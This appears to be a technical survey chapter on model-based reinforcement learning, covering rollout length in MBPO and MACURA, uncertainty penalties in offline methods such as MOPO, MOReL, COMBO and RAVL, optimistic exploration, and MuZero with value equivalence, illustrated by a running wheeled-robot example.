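The model was accurate enough to simulate 200 steps of hopping, but the policy learned less from rollouts of that length. A model that is accurate on one trajectory may still not be good enough to train on, because training keeps changing the policy. On the other tasks, the researchers either kept the rollout length k at 1 or raised it gradually to 25.

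Single steps did surprisingly well, outperforming recent methods that simulated longer runs from the starting state. In *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts*, Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2020) used only single steps. They argued that MBPO is inefficient because states picked at random produce many similar transitions. Their method more often picks states in which the current policy's action is rare in the simulated data. In preliminary experiments, it matched MBPO with a quarter of the policy updates and far fewer rollouts.

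### Did the policy exploit the model?

Janner and colleagues checked this on Hopper by running the trained policy in both the model and the real simulator. The cumulative returns were highly correlated, and they concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. They also replayed one 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread out until the regular hopping motion was barely recognizable, so long rollouts would have exposed the policy to large model errors.

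The correlation is weak evidence, because any two cumulative returns rise together as long as the robot keeps hopping. The stronger evidence is that the model tended to underestimate the real return on the other tasks too, whereas it would overestimate the return of a policy that exploited its errors. Even so, the model could have ranked a worse policy above a better one. As with *Dream-MPC*, testing the final policy cannot reveal a better one that the model undervalues.

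Short rollouts do not prevent all model exploitation either. Suppose the wheeled robot has real data from a spot touching the wall and from the dock on the other side, and the model wrongly predicts that one step takes it through the wall to the dock. The value function then learns that this spot is nearly as good as the dock, and further updates pass that value back to the states in front of it. The value function ends up favoring a complete route through the wall, even though each rollout is only one step long.

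One-step rollouts prevent the model from running on states it has predicted, where its errors usually grow fastest. They do not prevent errors the model makes from real states, which MBPO relies on the real environment to correct. For example, when the policy drives the robot at the wall, the robot stops, and the next round of training includes the collision. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings has no such correction, so truncated rollouts alone protect it less.

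### What short rollouts miss

A robot that is rewarded only for reaching a dock, and has never reached it, gains little from five-step rollouts. If every stored state is more than five steps from the dock, no rollout earns a reward, and the value function has no reward to learn from. A thirty-step rollout could reach the dock if the model were accurate enough. This weakness doesn't show up in tasks that reward running speed, because the robot earns a reward at every step.

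*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (Palenicek, Lutter and Peters, 2022) gave the agent a perfect model to test whether better models would make long rollouts worthwhile. Value expansion uses the model to improve the targets for the value function, not to produce extra training data. The agent simulates H steps from a real transition, adds up the discounted rewards, and uses its value function only for the state at the end.

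They tested the method on five simulated tasks with rollouts of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, using either a learned ensemble or the simulator itself as the model. With the simulator as a perfect model, agents needed clearly fewer real steps as the rollout length rose from 0 to 5, and on some tasks up to 10. Increasing the length from 20 to 30 gave no further improvement, and learning was slightly worse at 30 on Walker2d and Half-cheetah.

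With the learned model, rollouts longer than three or five steps slowed learning on every task except balancing a pendulum, and at 30 steps the agent could not solve Half-cheetah. Palenicek and colleagues were slightly more positive when they looked at whole learning curves. They found that longer rollouts helped on three of the five tasks but seriously hurt performance on Hopper and Half-cheetah.

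More accurate models would thus help value expansion, and model error explains why learned models do badly beyond a few steps. But model error is not the only limit, because longer rollouts stopped helping after about ten steps even without model error. The paper does not establish why. Janner and colleagues found something similar on Hopper with a learned model, where single-step value expansion was already hard to beat.

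These results depend on a value function that estimates rewards beyond the end of the rollout. A short horizon hurts planners without one much more. It hurt the five-step planners tested by Alrasheed and colleagues on distant goals, even when they planned with the true simulator. Five-step rollouts restrict MBPO much less, because its value function has already learned something about later rewards.

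### Letting uncertainty set the length

MBPO lengthens its rollouts on a fixed schedule, which assumes the model improves everywhere during training. But a model can be accurate in the middle of a room and inaccurate near the walls. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) introduces MACURA, which varies the length depending on where the rollout is. It continues a rollout while the networks in the ensemble agree and stops it when their disagreement exceeds a threshold.

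MACURA updates the threshold every round. It measures the disagreement after the first simulated step of each rollout, when the model has just left a real state, and finds the value that 95% of the rollouts stay below. The threshold is the average of these values over all rounds so far, multiplied by a constant that the user sets. No rollout exceeds ten steps, because small errors add up even where the networks agree. When many rollouts stop early and produce less data, the method also makes fewer policy updates.

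Frauenknecht and colleagues address the weakness of the safe-horizon formula, in which one bad prediction at the wall determines d for the whole environment. They prove a similar bound in which the worst-case error covers only the region where rollouts are allowed to go. The proof requires both the simulated run and the real run to stay inside this region, but the algorithm can check only the simulated one. It also has to use disagreement among the networks as a substitute for the true error, so the rollout continues if all the networks wrongly predict that the robot can pass through the wall.

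On most of the simulated robots, MACURA learned faster and reached a higher final level than MBPO and M2AC, an earlier method that also limits rollouts by uncertainty. The advantage was largest on complex robots such as Humanoid and Ant. The comparison is not entirely even, because MACURA added exploration noise to its actions in the real environment and the other two methods did not. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on Humanoid, so some of its lead there comes from better data.

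In the Humanoid experiments, setting the constant too high let rollouts continue into regions where the model was poor, and the policy exploited the model's errors. Setting it too low also made learning unstable, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that very short rollouts in familiar regions produce such a narrow range of data that the value function overfits. The threshold fell during training because rough data are good enough for learning to walk but not for refining the gait. Fixed thresholds made learning unstable.

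### What recent systems do

In 2024, five years after MBPO was published, Frauenknecht and colleagues still described it as the state of the art among Dyna-style methods. The method is best supported for agents that observe joint positions and speeds directly, and most of the evidence above comes from such agents.

The planners from 2026 that work from camera images also use few model steps. The models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* predict one state per block of actions, so a whole plan takes only five model steps. Errors have fewer steps in which to compound, although each prediction has to span more time. CEM still found adversarial plans within those five steps.

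*Dream-MPC* combines short rollouts with learned value functions when choosing actions, dividing the work between them essentially as MBPO does. Rollout length matters even more for the Dreamer agents, whose latest versions date from 2025, because disagreement, the usual warning of model error, can fail to reveal it. In the long rollouts tested by Berger and colleagues, disagreement fell as the error grew, so a rule like MACURA's would have let those rollouts continue.

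## Avoiding what the model does not know, or collecting data there

MBPO uses its next batch of real data to correct the model errors that remain despite short rollouts. In offline reinforcement learning, a behaviour policy collects a dataset once, and the agent trains on it without acting in the environment until training is over (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). This suits fields where trial and error is too expensive, such as robotics and education, or could hurt someone, such as driving and healthcare.

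An offline agent can only avoid the regions where its model is uncertain, but an agent that can still act in the environment may instead visit those regions to collect data.

### Subtracting the expected error from the reward

Offline agents need some protection against model exploitation, at least in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2012 that fitting a model to fixed data and then planning in it can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one, as Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues note in *MOReL* (2020).

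Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept most of MBPO and changed the reward. For each simulated step, the agent receives

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Where the model is reliable, u is small and the agent gets nearly the true reward. At the wall, u should be large. If the model predicts 0.81 for the drive through the wall and 0.66 for the door, a penalty of 0.2 at the wall is enough to make the door the better route.

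The argument for this penalty is that the return it produces never exceeds the true return, whatever the policy. As before, let T be the real environment and T′ the learned model, and let V be the policy's value function in the real environment. Imagine a robot that takes its first t steps in the model and all later steps in reality. With t = 0 it earns the true return, and as t grows its return approaches the predicted one. Moving one more step into the model changes the return only through the state where that step ends. The size of this change depends on

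G(s, a) = average V of the model's next states − average V of the real next states

Adding up the changes over all steps gives an exact identity:

predicted return − true return = g × (discounted sum of G along the model's rollout)

Suppose the policy always drives forward, and the model puts the robot on the far side of the wall on the first step, with the dock two steps further on. The true value is 0.9 on the far side of the wall and 0 in front of it. So G is 0.9 on the first step and 0 afterwards, and the prediction is too high by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is the entire predicted value.

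No agent can compute G, because V is the policy's value in the real environment. Yu and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. The first limits V. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then V lies between 0 and the effective horizon h, and a model that puts a share d of its probability on the wrong next states can shift the average V by at most h·d. The second assumption is that the agent has an error estimate u that is at least as large as d for every state and action. With λ = g·h, it follows that

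true return ≥ return in the model with the reward r − λ·u

An agent that maximizes the right-hand side raises a lower bound on its true return. Let E(π) be the total discounted penalty that a policy π collects in the model. The true return of the policy that MOPO finds is at least J(π, T) − 2E(π) for every π. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's return by up to E(π), and the algorithm then subtracts E(π) again. Suppose the behaviour policy earns 60 with a total penalty of 2, a bolder policy earns 75 with 5, and a reckless one earns 90 with 20. These give lower bounds of 56, 65 and 50, so MOPO's policy must earn at least 65.

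Each assumption has weaknesses. The first is mild, but Fan and Ramadge's objection applies to it. If a robot moves deterministically, d is 1 for any imperfect prediction, so with a discount of 0.99 the penalty would be 99 on nearly every step. Yu and colleagues also propose using the distance between the predicted and real next states, but this requires a limit on how steeply V can change, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

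Nobody has the u that the second assumption requires. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, and a person chooses λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Chua and colleagues had already noticed, with PETS, that training does not control predicted variances away from the data, where the penalty is needed. Later methods of this type typically use ensemble disagreement, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but disagreement has the weaknesses that Singh and Vakalis measured.

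### Stopping at the edge of the known

MOReL classifies a state-action pair as known only if the agent can guarantee that the model's error there is below a threshold. All other pairs count as unknown, even where the model happens to be right. In the model, an unknown action sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a fixed negative reward at each step. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0.9, HALT has a value of −10, so the drive at the wall has a return of −9 instead of 0.81.

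MOPO's agent can take a few risky actions, accept the penalty, and then return to states that the data covers well, whereas MOReL's agent cannot return. Yu and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of MOPO's softer penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues also calculate how far this caution can leave MOReL's policy behind the best possible one. With plenty of data, the gap depends on how soon the best policy does something unknown. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, the gap is at most 20 × 0.9ᵗ, where t is the number of known steps before that happens. That comes to 2.4 after twenty steps and 16.2 after two. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no offline algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap. If the recordings never show anything like the best route, the lack of data stops the agent from finding it, rather than its caution.

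### What the penalties achieved

D4RL is a standard set of recordings for offline learning. Its scores run from about 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert. The table averages the MOPO paper's results over three simulated robots (Half-cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). Imitation means copying the recorded actions, and BRAC-v is a model-free method that penalizes departures from the behaviour policy.

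| Source of the recordings | Imitation | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Partly trained policy ("medium") | 23.9 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Everything recorded during training ("mixed") | 20.5 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium and expert policies together | 51.4 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |

The penalty improved on plain MBPO in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and data. The exception was Hopper with medium and expert data, where the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24, while imitation reached 112. MOPO did best on the varied mixed data. It did worse than BRAC-v on the medium data, and Yu and colleagues suspect that recordings from one policy contain too few different actions to train a good model.

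MBPO did better than expected from the theory. Without any protection, it averaged 23.5 over the twelve combinations, compared with 4.1 for Soft Actor-Critic, which learned from the same recordings without a model.

The clearest evidence for using a learned model came from a task that the recordings did not show. Yu and colleagues took data from a cheetah learning to run and replaced the reward with one for jumping as high as possible while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, MBPO 2,971, and the best model-free method 1,070. On a similar task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO scored 2,531, only slightly above the best recorded episode (2,312), and MBPO scored 14.

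MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations in its own tests, and the best earlier method led in 5.

### Caution without an estimate of uncertainty

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), a team with members from both MOPO and MOReL, found uncertainty estimates inaccurate in some offline tasks and stopped using them in *COMBO*. COMBO learns its value function, Q, by fitting the Bellman equation to a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions, as MBPO does, but it also lowers Q for the states and actions that the current policy meets in the model and raises Q for those in the recordings.

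Where a state and action are equally common in the real and simulated data, the two adjustments cancel. Drives at the wall occur only in the simulated data, so their values fall, even if every network in an ensemble agrees that the robot will get through. A penalty on disagreement would miss that case. The drawback is that the value of a good new route falls too, because it also occurs only in the simulated data.

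COMBO proves, under its assumptions, that the learned Q-values are a lower bound on the true ones. It also chooses the algorithm's settings from the recorded data alone. Researchers had commonly tuned offline methods with test runs in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of learning without it. COMBO had the highest score in 9 of the 12 D4RL combinations it was tested on.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) puts the caution into the model by adversarially changing the learned transitions during training, so the policy has to do well under transitions chosen to lower its return.

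### Failure with a perfect model

The papers behind these methods attributed offline failures mainly to model errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero and these methods all become the same algorithm. The table shows average scores over three D4RL datasets per robot. MOBILE was the strongest penalty method at the time, and RAVL is the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

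| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE fails almost completely on Walker2d. Model exploitation cannot be the cause, because there are no model errors to exploit.

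Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. Suppose the recordings cover positions 0 to 5 along a corridor, the robot moves at most one position per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. A rollout that starts at 5 can reach 8, but only on its last step. The training data therefore contain a transition from 7 to 8 but none that starts at 8. The update for the move from 7 to 8 uses the Q-values at 8, which no update corrects.

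If the untrained network happens to output 5 for some action at position 8, where the true value is 0, the learned value becomes 4.5 at position 7, 4.05 at position 6, and so on back along the corridor. The policy then heads for position 8. The error can also grow, because raising the network's output at 7 tends to raise it at 8 as well. Sims and colleagues call positions like 8 "edge-of-reach" states, which some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. An online agent would go to position 8 and find no reward there, and later rollouts could start from it.

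In the D4RL experiments, Q-values grew exponentially during training. Model errors could have caused this only if predicted rewards had been around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues also built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane and the model is exact. Learning failed when they cut the rollouts from 30 steps to 10. It succeeded again when they inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

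RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each update. The estimates are similar for states the functions have trained on and differ for other states, so the minimum is low mainly at the edge of reach. The penalties in earlier methods correlate with these differences because the model also tends to be uncertain far from the recorded data. Sims and colleagues conclude that those penalties worked largely by accident.

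Their own comparison supports this, at least for D4RL. On a later release of the benchmark's data, the average scores over twelve combinations of task and dataset are 80.0 for MOBILE, 77.3 for RAVL, 70.3 for MOPO, 67.7 for RAMBO and 66.8 for COMBO. EDAC, which also takes the lowest of several value estimates but has no dynamics model, averages 76.0, so caution about values alone comes within 4 points of the best of these averages. RAVL does gain clearly from its model on Half-cheetah, where it scores 78.7 on the medium data against 65.9 for EDAC.

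The experiment does not show that model errors are harmless. Sims and colleagues note that models of the D4RL robots are highly accurate, and they expect both problems to occur together elsewhere. It also does not show that offline agents can do without caution, because RAVL is cautious about values instead of predictions. An agent with a model accurate enough for full-length rollouts would need less caution of either kind, since the problem in the simple task came from cutting the rollouts short.

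The penalty on model uncertainty is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with PPO to train policies for real robots. Robots are a harder case than D4RL, and the argument from model error is probably stronger there.

### Acting on the doubtful prediction

An agent that can act in its environment corrects an error in its model soon after exploiting it, because the failed attempt enters the training data. Data aggregation is this loop of planning, acting and retraining on all the data collected so far. The name comes from DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 algorithm that retrains a policy on its own runs after an expert has corrected them. Ross and Bagnell applied the idea to dynamics models in 2012, and PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO use some form of it.

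The loop is efficient because the planner collects data where the model's errors affect its choices. But it misses errors that make a good plan look bad, like the wall that the model wrongly predicted on open floor. Suppose the robot has a third route, a gap between two shelves that it has never tried:

| Route | Predicted return | Uncertainty | Prediction minus uncertainty | Prediction plus uncertainty | True return |
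|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Wall | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

An offline agent that subtracts the uncertainty from its prediction takes the door. An online agent that trusts the prediction tries the wall, hits it, and from then on takes the door, because the gap still looks worse than the door. An online agent that adds the uncertainty to its prediction also hits the wall first, but then tries the gap and discovers that it is the best route.

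The third rule is optimism under uncertainty. Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, compare ways of putting it into practice. PETS maximizes the average return over its models, which Bayrooti and colleagues call greedy exploitation and consider generally inefficient for exploring. Thompson sampling draws one plausible model at the start of each episode and plans as if it were true. If one model in five allows the gap, the robot will try it in about one episode in five. A method called H-UCRL lets the planner choose the outcome itself, anywhere within the model's margin of error:

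next state = μ(s, a) + β·Σ(s, a)·η, with η between −1 and 1

Here μ is the predicted next state, Σ is the uncertainty, β sets the width of the margin, and the planner picks the η that leads to the highest return. H-UCRL treats the reward function as known. Bayrooti and colleagues instead learn the next state and the reward together, so the agent is optimistic only about combinations of the two that are plausible given the data. Their method learned at least as fast as the alternatives on standard tasks, and much faster where rewards were rare, actions were penalized or parts of the environment were hard to reach. This fits the example, since trusting the prediction fails only when the better route doesn't look better yet.

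### When errors are expensive to discover

An optimistic planner seeks out the predictions that MOPO penalizes, so it makes sense only where mistakes do little harm. If a wheeled robot's model contains twenty false shortcuts that all look better than the door, then in the worst case the robot fails twenty times before it tries the door. At one minute per attempt, this takes twenty minutes, which is tolerable. It would be unacceptable for a car to learn about pedestrians this way, because even one failure could injure someone.

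Errors can also take a lot of data to detect. The robot can discover a wall from one collision, but to tell a corridor that people block on 20% of trips from one that they block on 25%, it would need about 1,100 trips through each, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

### Training on the planner's own plans

Data aggregation is easiest in a simulator, where failures do little harm. After finding that a gradient-based planner exploited DINO-WM on PointMaze, Agrawal and colleagues tried a form of data aggregation they call online world modelling. They ran the planner on the model, executed its plans in the simulator, added the true outcomes to the data and trained the model further.

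Their second method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it looks for the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome despite that change. The table shows success rates from the paper's 2026 revision. The first three columns use the gradient-based planner.

| Task | Original model | Online training | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
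|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Agrawal and colleagues found that online training, which adds data from the planner's own failures, did not help on two of the three tasks. Adversarial training matched or beat CEM on all three, and planning took about a tenth of the time. It also reduced the gap between predicted and true cost, which online training left as large as before. They also plotted predicted cost as a function of the actions. Adversarial training made this surface smoother and removed many of the dips where a gradient-based planner gets stuck, while online training hardly changed it.

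Adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input, much as smoothing the value function helped MBPO with a single network. This works well against a planner that follows the model's gradients. But every training target still comes from the original recordings, so adversarial training could not teach the model about a wall that the robot never hits in them. The model could learn about the wall from a single executed plan that runs into it.

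### Correcting the model by judging its predictions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues look for a correction that requires neither new recordings nor the avoidance of uncertain regions. A person may be unable to demonstrate a near-collision safely, but can easily see that a simulated robot has passed through a wall. Their method therefore shows two predicted transitions, asks which is more realistic, and trains the dynamics model on the answer. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, it treats the chance that a person prefers the first as

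p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.1 to the robot stopping at the wall and 0.9 to it passing through, so it predicts that a person will choose stopping only 10% of the time. When the person does choose stopping, training moves probability from passing through to stopping.

Each answer carries little information, so in small grid-based games the model needed about a million answers to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW needs fewer answers because it starts its simulated transitions more often from states where an ensemble disagrees. With 1,600 answers on mazes of four sizes, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 84–88% to 94–97%, compared with 90–93% for questions about randomly chosen states. In the puzzle game Sokoban, questions about random states made an already trained model worse, apparently because training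 overwrote correct predictions, whereas RENEW improved it.

These answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with people, who make mistakes. RENEW's choice of questions also depends on disagreement among the networks, so it will rarely ask about a wall that every network predicts the robot can pass through. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the repair by prediction error and disagreement, not by how well a planner does in the repaired model. In the largest maze, the repaired model still got about one transition in twenty wrong, and a planner may need only one wall that the model wrongly treats as passable to exploit it.

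## MuZero and models trained only to predict value

The methods so far train a dynamics model to predict the next state, then limit the damage when a planner exploits its errors. MuZero instead changes what the model learns to predict, and it uses no ensemble or uncertainty penalty.

### Accurate models that plan badly

An ordinary dynamics model is trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded next states. Reward plays no part in this training, although the planner optimizes only reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested how much the two goals can diverge.

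"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared the likelihood of learned models with the reward their planners earned, using 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for Half-cheetah, all trained with PETS. Models that gave a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread over all states and actions.

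They also took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The test shows only that such models exist, since nobody would train a model this way. But choosing between the two models by likelihood alone would not favor the original.

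The mismatch does more harm when the model is too small to predict everything. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts camera images and uses its limited capacity on the background instead of small moving objects. A four-pixel ball makes up 0.04% of a 96-by-96-pixel image, so predicting it wrongly hardly affects the average error, even if the whole game depends on the ball.

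Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to the best route. The agent then learned cart-pole from less data, but the method requires knowing the best route in advance. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the true return. A classifier is trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones, the model is trained to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the simulation looks unrealistic. This method performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys and categorizes the many other remedies. MuZero's remedy is to stop predicting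 the next state.

### Three networks and their training targets

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a large block of numbers. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari, they are the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
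- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the policy prior.

Suppose training picks the position after move 40 from a stored game of Go. The representation network encodes it. The dynamics network then receives the five moves that the players really made next, one at a time, but none of the resulting board positions. This gives six hidden states, numbered k = 0 to 5, and the training algorithm compares the predictions from each with what happened at move 40 + k:

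| Prediction | Target in board games | Target in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Share of the search that each move received | Same |
| Value | Final result: −1, 0 or 1 | Rewards over the next ten steps, plus the search's value estimate at the tenth |
| Reward | None | Observed reward |

The loss is the sum of these errors over the six hidden states, plus a small penalty on large weights:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + penalty, for k = 0 to 5

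In board games, the value error is the squared difference. If the player won and the network predicted 0.4, the error is 0.6², or 0.36. The Atari target adds up discounted rewards and then lets the search estimate the rest:

z = u₁ + g·u₂ + … + g⁹·u₁₀ + g¹⁰·ν₁₀

Here u is an observed reward, ν₁₀ is the value that the tree search computed ten steps later, and the discount g is 0.997. Training adjusts all three networks together, so an error in the value predicted for move 45 also changes how the representation network encodes move 40.

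MuZero's loss doesn't compare hidden states with any target. No network has to reconstruct the board or the screen, and the hidden state that the dynamics network computes for move 45 doesn't have to match the one that the representation network would compute from the real board. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the hidden states as free to represent the position in whatever way helps predict policies, values and rewards.

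Unlike an ordinary one-step model, MuZero's dynamics model is trained partly on its own predictions, because four of the five dynamics steps in training start from a hidden state that the network predicted. But this training goes only five steps ahead and covers only moves that were actually played.

### One simulation of the tree search

MuZero chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The root of the tree is the hidden state of the current position. For every action at every node, the search stores the prior P, the number of visits n and the average value Q. Each simulation has three stages:

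1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches one that it has never tried. The score is

   Q + P · c · √N / (1 + n), with c = 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652)

   where N is the total number of visits to all actions at that node.
2. Expansion. The dynamics network computes the reward and hidden state that follow the new action. The prediction network gives this state a value and a prior for each of its actions.
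3. Backup. For each action on the path, the search adds up the predicted rewards that follow it and the value of the new state, all discounted. If the total is G, the new average is (n·Q + G) / (n + 1), and n rises by one.

Suppose move A has 30 visits, an average value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.7, while move B has 7 visits, an average value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.3. With N = 37, the scores are 0.77 for A and 0.79 for B. The search follows B, even though A has the higher average, because B has had far fewer visits. If the new position at the end of the path has a value of 0.9, and there are no rewards or discounting along the path, B's average rises to (7 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 8 = 0.55.

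Atari scores have no fixed range, so the search rescales every Q value to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. After the last simulation, MuZero samples its move based on the visit counts at the root. Each move's share of the visits is also the policy target for training.

CEM refits its distribution to the sequences with the best predictions, so one prediction that is far too high can shift it a lot. MuZero's search averages predictions, so a prediction of 0.9 among nine predictions of 0.1 gives only 0.18. Averaging doesn't help if the model overrates everything that follows a move, because each further visit then adds another high value to the average.

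### Where AlphaZero needs the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game in three places, and MuZero replaces each of them:

| Use of the rules | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | Exact simulator | Dynamics network |
| Legal moves | Sets the prior of illegal moves to zero at every node | Does so only at the root |
| End of the game | Stops and uses the true result | Continues and uses the predicted value |

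MuZero's search can include illegal moves and continue past the end of a game. The network learns in training to keep predicting the same value after a game ends, whatever actions follow. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the network quickly learning to give almost no probability to illegal moves, because these never occur in its training games.

An illegal move deep in the tree is much like the drive through the wall. No recorded game shows what follows it, but the dynamics network will still output a hidden state with some value. The low prior keeps the search away from it. MuZero also still gets some information about the rules, since the environment supplies the legal moves in the current position and the results of its games.

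### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model needs to get right if the agent uses it only to compute values. They start from the Bellman equation. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, one Bellman update at state s is the average, over the actions π might take and the states that might follow, of

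r + g·v(s′)

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. If the only function assigns 1 to every state, the update is the expected reward plus the discount factor g, wherever the action leads. Every model with the right rewards is then value equivalent to the real environment, however wrong its transitions are.

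Each additional policy or function can rule out more models. With 100 states, 4 actions and known rewards, a transition model has up to 40,000 free parameters by their count. If the policies cover all four actions, each new independent function removes 400 of these, so 100 such functions leave only the true environment.

Value equivalence is useful because an agent can stop well before that point. In experiments on two small grid tasks and cart-pole, Grimm and colleagues trained models of restricted complexity on data from random actions. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially under the tightest restrictions.

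*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to choose functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the real environment. Even when the set contains every policy, many different models can satisfy this condition, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in reality. The set only needs to contain all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

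In one example, an agent moves through a grid of four rooms. The proper value-equivalent model often moves the agent diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, so it would score poorly on an ordinary measure of prediction error. But because it gives every policy the right value, it cannot reverse the ranking of any two policies. It is therefore one of the harmless exceptions in the theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

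### Two corridors

Suppose the wheeled robot starts in either a left or a right corridor, which have different wallpaper. In both corridors, driving forward leads to a dock worth 1, and the side door leads to an empty closet worth 0. A model can give both corridors the same hidden state. That state doesn't record the wallpaper or which corridor the robot is in, but the model still predicts every policy's return correctly.

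In a second building, the left side door leads to a better dock worth 2, and the right side door leads to a staircase, where the robot falls and gets −5. The robot's behaviour policy always drives forward.

| Corridor and action | First building | Second building | Merged model of the second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, side door | 0 | 2 | 2 |
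| Right, side door | 0 | −5 | 2 |

Again, merging the corridors doesn't increase the training loss. The robot has recorded the same rewards, values and policies in both, so the merged model is proper value equivalent for the policy "always forward". But it can make only one prediction for the side door, and the recordings don't determine what that should be. If it happens to predict 2, the planner sends a robot in the right corridor down the stairs. If it predicts −5, a robot in the left corridor never finds the better dock.

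Adding the policy "always take the side door" to the set would rule out the merge, since its value is 2 in one corridor and −5 in the other. A single fall and a single visit to the better dock would also rule it out, because the model would then have to make different predictions for the same action in the two corridors. A model trained to predict camera images would have to keep the corridors apart from the start because their wallpaper differs. It might still be wrong about the stairs, but it could make that error without also being wrong about the better dock.

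The merged model is also harder to reuse. If someone moved the dock to the left corridor only, the model's hidden state would lack the information the robot needs. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that objective mismatch in general is often acceptable while an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

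### Which policies the guarantee covers

MuZero's training resembles the "always forward" case. Grimm and colleagues (2021) prove that the square of the proper value-equivalence error is at most a constant times MuZero's loss, so a small loss guarantees a small error, but only for the behaviour policy. The proof simplifies MuZero by replacing the loss it uses in Atari with squared errors and treating the values from the search as equal to those from the network. It also assumes that the value errors are not concentrated in rarely visited states.

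Their more optimistic 2020 paper conjectured that MuZero trains on enough different policies and functions to cover approximately what planning requires, and that this might explain its strong results. The later proof supports a much narrower claim.

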